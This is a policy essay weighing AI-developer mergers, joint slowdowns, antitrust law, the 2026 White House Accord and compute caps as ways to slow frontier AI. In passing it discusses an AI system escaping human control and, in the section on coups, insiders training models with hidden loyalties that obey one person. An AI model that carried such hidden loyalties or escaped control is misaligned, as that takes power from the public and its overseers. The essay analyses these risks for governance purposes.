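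Forethought and Belfield both describe a plan that combines the two purposes. The project would first use its pooled compute to build a bigger lead over China, then use that lead to work on safety once the systems became dangerous. By the arithmetic above, pooling would gain at most about 11 months. Forethought adds that the plan might defeat itself, because China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently, and politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to call a pause. People who want consolidation because it would slow AI therefore have reason to be wary of supporting a merger whose backers want to beat China.

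### Whether new rivals would appear at home

If the merged project slowed down, other companies could overtake it. That would be hard if AI were a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Korinek and Vipra see forces pushing AI that way. Training a frontier model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the developer with the most users can spread its costs furthest, and one general model can serve many uses. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their work, adds that developers may combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of products that use AI.

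When they wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, they report, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4.

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate roughly that OpenAI spends $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to serve its users, and earns more than $10 billion in revenue. On those numbers, two companies splitting the market would spend $7 billion instead of $6 billion, and both could make money. One company would still be cheaper, so the market could still be a natural monopoly, but the extra $1 billion is too small to keep a rival out.

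The waste is larger if we count all research and not just the final training run. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. If serving all users costs $5 billion and each company's research costs another $5 billion, one company spends $10 billion and two spend $15 billion in total. At that ratio, a second company has a much harder time surviving, though it may still manage by offering something different. Goldstein and Salib note that some customers prefer one model's manner or coding, and pay for several models.

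Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that followers can copy last year's best model cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. At the estimated rate, the cost would have fallen only to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek either trained its model unusually efficiently or left out costs that OpenAI had counted. Goldstein and Salib accept that the $5 million excludes earlier research.

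They also doubt that the company with the most users will pull ahead because of its data. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. This depends more on well-designed problems than on records of user chats.

All this is persuasive about the market for good models but less so about the frontier, where Goldstein and Salib count only about four companies. Companies that follow the frontier depend on others to advance it. Goldstein and Salib oppose a state-backed monopoly because they expect it to be disastrous for innovation. They argue that even experts disagree about which research will work, and that only many separate attempts can settle the question. Someone who wanted AI to slow down could accept the same reasoning and favour the monopoly.

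Departing staff have founded some of the strongest rivals. Former OpenAI employees who disliked its commercial direction started Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023, and its model ranked among the world's top three within 17 months. A merger would give many researchers a reason to leave. A deliberately slow project would lose the ones most eager to go faster, and investors would see that the leader was not advancing.

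Entry has become more expensive since then. Belfield projects that training runs will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and xAI's successor has been renting a large data centre to Anthropic. Even so, a government that wanted to keep a slow project alone at the frontier could not rely on high costs to keep rivals out. It would need to license frontier training or control who can buy the best chips, as in the later stages of Belfield's plan.

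### Rivals abroad

Those controls would not bind developers in other countries. The closest rivals are Chinese companies, many of which publish open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long each open-weight model took to match a score that a publicly available proprietary model had already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten it, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

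Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates that this length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap may be shrinking. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but Epoch AI's index gives a similar average of four months. American laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released, which would make the true gap longer.

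Rivals that trail the leader partly depend on its progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect the models' answers and train on them. If the leader slowed, its rivals would have fewer new capabilities to copy.

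But the followers would also have more to gain. American companies already use Chinese models widely. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, but some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms. A Chinese developer that took the lead from a stalled American project could charge for its models.

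American politicians would probably not wait for that to happen. The House committees already want a national effort to build American open-weight models, and they have warned that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### How much of the slowdown would reach the rest of the world

To estimate roughly how much the foreign rivals matter, suppose they start four months behind the merged American project. While they trail, they can learn from it and keep up the old pace. Once they catch up, they have nobody to copy, so they advance only as fast as their own compute allows.

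Under the square-root rule, a Chinese developer with an eighth of OpenAI's compute would progress at about 35 percent of the old pace. If China put all of its roughly 1 million H100-equivalents into one project, that project would have 59 percent of OpenAI's compute and progress at 77 percent of the old pace. The last column is for the case where followers don't need a leader at all. The delays are measured two years after the merger, in months of progress at the old pace.

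| Pace of the American project | Delay in the United States | World delay if rivals alone manage 35% | 77% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old pace | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| A tenth of the old pace | 22 months | 17 months | 9 months | 4 months |

If the followers could keep up the old pace alone, the world would lose only as much time as they were behind at the start, however much the American project slowed. That would be about two months by Raschka's figure for Kimi at its release, or seven by Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023. The evidence on compute makes it unlikely that they could keep up that pace for now. Some of China's AI chips have to run services for users, so 77 percent is probably too high for a single project, although smuggled and rented chips would add something.

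My estimate lies between the first two cases. Over two years, a moderate American slowdown would slow the world frontier by about two-thirds as much or more, but a near-stop would slow it by perhaps only half as much. The effect would shrink over a longer period, because Chinese companies would have time to build more chips and their government would have more reason to pay for them. A merged project could also hold its rivals back by keeping its models private, since they could not train on the models' answers, but it would have to deny the models to its own public as well.

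## What consolidation would cost in accountability, and the alternatives

If a merged American project kept its models private, the American public would have to rely on the project's own claims about what the models could do. This loss of scrutiny is probably the biggest drawback of consolidation. But consolidation also has advantages for regulators.

### What a regulator would gain

An agency with 30 inspectors could send ten to each of three developers or all 30 to one. With one developer, the inspectors would learn one set of safety procedures and hold one management responsible. The merged companies would also stop racing each other. Hadshar and Davidson accept this in their analysis for Forethought but think the gain may be modest. Teams inside one project can still race, and a government could restrain separate companies by regulating them. Rivalry can also improve safety, since companies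 may publish safety research to look responsible or compete for customers who want safer products.

A single project could also be easier to protect from theft of its model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone with enough chips run the model. If each developer had an independent 10 percent chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft a year would be 27 percent with three developers and 10 percent with one. A single project would also probably get the government's best protection.

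But breaking into the merged project would give a thief every company's work at once, so spies would try harder and might start earlier. If that raised the project's yearly risk from 10 to 27 percent, the advantage would be gone. A government could also require separate companies to improve their security. If that cut each company's risk to 3.5 percent, the chance of at least one theft among the three would be about 10 percent. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal from it and would have even more reason to try.

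### What goes with the last rival

An outsider has to understand how AI systems work to tell whether a developer is hiding a dangerous flaw, and many of the people with that knowledge work for the developer's rivals. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). A sole developer would have no comparable rival to test its models. Its staff would also risk more by speaking out, because a researcher who resigned could not continue the same work at a competitor.

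Consolidation into a single developer would leave a regulator unable to compare developers' claims. If three developers say that a safety fix will take two, three and nine months, the regulator knows to question the one that said nine, but if the only developer says nine months, the regulator has no other estimate to check it against.

The regulator's strongest threat, suspension, would also be less believable. A regulator can suspend one of three developers while customers move to the other two, but suspending the only developer would cut off every hospital, bank and government office that relied on it. AT&T benefited from this kind of dependence in the 1950s, when the Defense Department lobbied against breaking it up.

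The public would probably pay more and wait longer. In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel's prices were about 50 percent higher without AMD. A sole AI developer could also hold back its best models, since customers would have no competitor to switch to. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if the developer kept each model to itself for a year, its staff would be using systems that could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as the public's systems could.

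When everyone relies on one supplier, its mistakes also affect everyone. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, while computers running other companies' security software kept working. Suppose each AI developer has a 5 percent chance a year of a failure that takes its models out of service. The chance that everyone loses service in a given year is then 5 percent with one developer, but one in 8,000 with three developers that fail independently.

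Some failures, such as an AI system escaping human control, would harm people whichever model they use. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent with three developers and 5 percent with one. Consolidation could therefore make a catastrophe less likely while making ordinary breakdowns much more disruptive.

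### One developer and one government

Hadshar and Davidson fear that consolidation would concentrate power, partly by bringing AI developers closer to government. They expect developers to work closely with the US government however many there are, but the president and senior officials can pay close attention to only a few companies. With a single project, the same small group could end up running both the government and the most capable AI. The project would gain the state's money and legal authority, and officials would have no independent developer to contradict them.

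Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why this concentration of power could be worse than earlier ones. Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs many soldiers and officials to go along, and some may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. A head of state might openly deploy systems that obey only one person, or an insider might train a model with hidden loyalties. A small group might also keep the models best at planning and hacking for itself.

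Hidden loyalties would be harder to discover in a single project, because few independent experts could examine its models. The project could also more easily keep its best model to itself, since it would not have to sell that model to keep up with competitors.

Having several developers is only a partial protection, because a few companies can collude and one government can pressure all of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without any coup. Governments have to serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could weaken that need no matter who develops it.

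Whether a merger is worth the danger depends largely on how likely an AI catastrophe would be without it. Suppose a merger halves that risk but adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes lasting power, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger is then worthwhile only if the original risk was above 10 percent. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals nobody intended, below 10 percent. Gan assumes a 75 percent risk in a full-speed race, in which case the merger would avert 37.5 points of risk.

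Hadshar and Davidson say they have not modelled this trade-off, and they list other ways they could be wrong. Separate companies might be impossible to secure, or a government might never manage to regulate the race between them. A well-designed single project would also be better than several badly regulated companies.

### Whether written rules could replace rivals

Forethought suggests several rules for a single project. The project could be confined to the first stage of training and to safety testing, with many companies adapting its models and competing to sell them. The law could bar it from political lobbying and from investing in the media. Under competition, a company that treats customers badly loses them to rivals without anyone having to enforce a rule. But the people in charge of a powerful project might change its rules or ignore them, and Hadshar and Davidson had not seen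 a plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

Company charters are often too vague to enforce. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or what counts as close. It gives only an example of a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

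A board can have clear legal powers and still be unable to use them. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. If there were only one developer, its staff could not threaten to leave for a rival, so its board might have more authority over them. But the board would have less authority over a government that owned or funded the project.

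A government that owned the project would also be regulating itself. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics said this made it lax about safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies.

Licensing rules look more promising because they keep potential rivals in business. The 1956 decree that freed AT&T's patents led other companies to invent more wherever they could reach customers. Forethought proposes something similar for AI. The leading developer would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) used for its best model. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, buyers would be about a year behind. They could then check many of the leader's claims and take over some of its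 customers if it failed. The rule would still need an enforcer, but companies that depended on the weights would complain loudly if the rule lapsed.

### How long it takes to undo a merger

The lawsuit that broke up AT&T began in November 1974, and the company gave up its local networks in January 1984. Counting from an earlier lawsuit filed in 1949, the effort took nearly 35 years. Later cases have also been slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

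AI could change a great deal in that time. The 18-month takeoff in Gan's starting case would last less than a sixth as long as the period between the 1974 lawsuit and the breakup.

In some ways an AI developer would be easier to split than a telephone company. Each successor could have an exact copy of the models, and the owner could hand over whole data centres. But staff who had worked together for years would take the same ideas into every successor, so the variety of approaches would return slowly. A court-ordered breakup also works only if the organisation obeys the court, and the worst outcome of consolidation is a project that can ignore court orders.

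A government could make a merger easier to reverse by having the project end on a set date unless lawmakers voted to renew it. It could also make the merged laboratories work separately at first, as competition authorities required of Western Digital and Hitachi's disk business. But the laboratories would then gain less from pooling their compute.

### Carmakers accused of going slow together

Companies can also slow down together without merging. The best-known American example of how this might work is the US government's case against carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls, which ended in a consent decree in 1969. The government said the conspiracy began in 1953. The companies shared their pollution-control patents without charge, so none could gain much by inventing a better device, and they agreed to introduce new equipment on the same dates.

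According to the government, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That year California approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which under state law made exhaust controls mandatory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own devices in time.

If the government was right, four rivals held back a technology for about a decade with no formal penalty for cheating. Sharing patents for free would have helped them do this by removing the reward for being first, much as immediate publication does in Gan's model. The delay ended when outsiders proved the industry's joint estimate wrong. Such proof would be much harder if nobody else could build the technology.

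A European case provides stronger evidence than the American settlement, because the companies admitted what they had done. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and from 2009 to 2014 they colluded to avoid competing on it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

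In both cases the delay harmed the public by keeping dirtier cars on the road. Supporters of an AI slowdown say delay would benefit the public, but American competition law leaves little room for that argument.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Judges treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

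An agreement to pause AI development looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead examines four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

| How developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails a safety test | Considerable, because it resembles a limit on output |
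| Each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Still a risk, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires them to pause | None under competition law |

OpenAI took the first route on 28 September 2026, when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

Developers could not count on a court to accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

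Joint safety research has more protection. A 1984 law puts research ventures under the rule of reason, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standard-setting bodies in 2004. Ventures that notify the government in advance also owe at most actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. If an unlawful agreement cost 50 million subscribers $12 each per year, actual damages would be $600 million for each year and triple damages would be $1.8 billion.

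Felstead thinks the law probably covers joint work on safety tests but not an agreement to pause, because it excludes deals that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and that officials can review. Congress has already exempted companies that share information about cyberattacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for dangers from frontier AI models.

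The Justice Department and the FTC also published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines would not have helped much with a general pause. They presumed joint research was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes, and a pause covering every frontier developer would leave none.

### The 2026 fight over an exemption

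The law became a practical problem in September 2026. In his essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed his proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

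Six days later, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The users say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation. The case will depend largely on whether the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement, since competitors do not break the law just by watching and imitating each other.

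The subscribers might lose less than they say. If every developer spent less on research, more chips would be free to serve customers, who would wait longer for better models but could use the current ones more. Gan points out that this does not show customers would be better off overall.

The AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption has little support in Washington. They asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How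 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown among today's leading companies could protect them from newcomers and let them spend less. But they would gain even more from a merger, which would also end the race, with no outside check.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of experts whether safety agreements need special protection. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. These letters would not stop private lawsuits, and a new administration could take a different position. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

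### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It also promised an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

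The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Its text allows for the steps to become law later. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

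The accord sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan estimates what better safety work could achieve while the race continues. If every developer raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on research, it would fall to 4 percent. The difference is so large because, without the rule, developers in the model respond to lower risk by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. That leaves no compute for customers, which a real company could not sustain for long, so Gan probably understates what audits could do.

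Audits could also provide some of the scrutiny that a merger would remove, but the companies do not have to publish the results. The accord has them meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. Standards for testing models carry much less legal risk than an agreement on when to release them.

### Limiting compute or research by law

A law that bound every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, and it would not give rivals the lead as one company's restraint would. But a common rule on the share of computing used for research would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers inside a data centre, and a developer could disguise some experiments as ordinary use. Every developer would gain from cheating in secret while the others obeyed. Auditors would need developers' internal computing records and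 employees willing to report violations.

A compute cap would be easier to check. It would limit how much computation a developer could use for one training run or for research as a whole. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the chip supply already depends on a few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, whose output officials could track. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training to help decide which general-purpose models face its strictest duties, though it does not forbid larger runs.

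A cap on the size of training runs would weaken over time because developers would find ways to do more with the same compute. Suppose the compute in the largest runs would otherwise double every seven months, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Effective compute, which combines both trends, would then double about every 3.7 months. If a cap froze the size of training runs, effective compute would still double every eight months, a little less than half as fast. Developers could also use more compute to run each model for longer, which a cap on training would not limit.

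Lifting either limit could cause a rush. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, developers could increase their largest run by about that much as soon as a one-year cap ended. In Gan's model, rapid advances carry their own risk, so a government would do better to raise the limit in steps.

Neither limit would bind developers abroad without an international agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but it falls far short of such an agreement. Trump said he did not want to cooperate much with China because the United States was ahead.

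The table's estimates of slowing come from the earlier calculations and leave out foreign rivals, who would reduce the effect of all four measures. The other columns are judgements. A common rule and a compute cap look better than either kind of consolidation on accountability and ease of reversal, and a government could use a cap to make cheating on a common rule harder.

| Measure | Likely slowing | Enforceability | Cost in accountability | Ease of reversal |
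|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip monopoly | 5–11% if all buyers paid Nvidia's prices; 19–38% if research compute halved; possibly a speed-up if the owner favoured frontier developers | High where the owner controls the factories; smuggling and foreign chipmakers weaken it | High: one owner decides who can build AI | Low: rebuilding a lost supplier takes years |
| One merged developer | Anything from a speed-up of up to 73% to a near-stop, depending on its aims | High at home only if the state also blocks newcomers | Very high: no equal can check it, and it may merge with state power | Low: AT&T's breakup took a decade, and a powerful project might resist |
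| Common rule | Potentially the largest: a takeoff of up to 69 months instead of 18 in Gan's model | Moderate: research is easy to disguise, so it needs strong audits | Low: rivals remain, though the regulator gains power | High: the law can expire, but with a risk of a rush |
| Compute cap | Effective compute grows about half as fast if training runs stop growing; less as developers adapt | Fairly high for large data centres, lower for smuggled or rented chips | Low to moderate: rivals remain, but officials decide who may train large models | High if officials raise the limit in steps |
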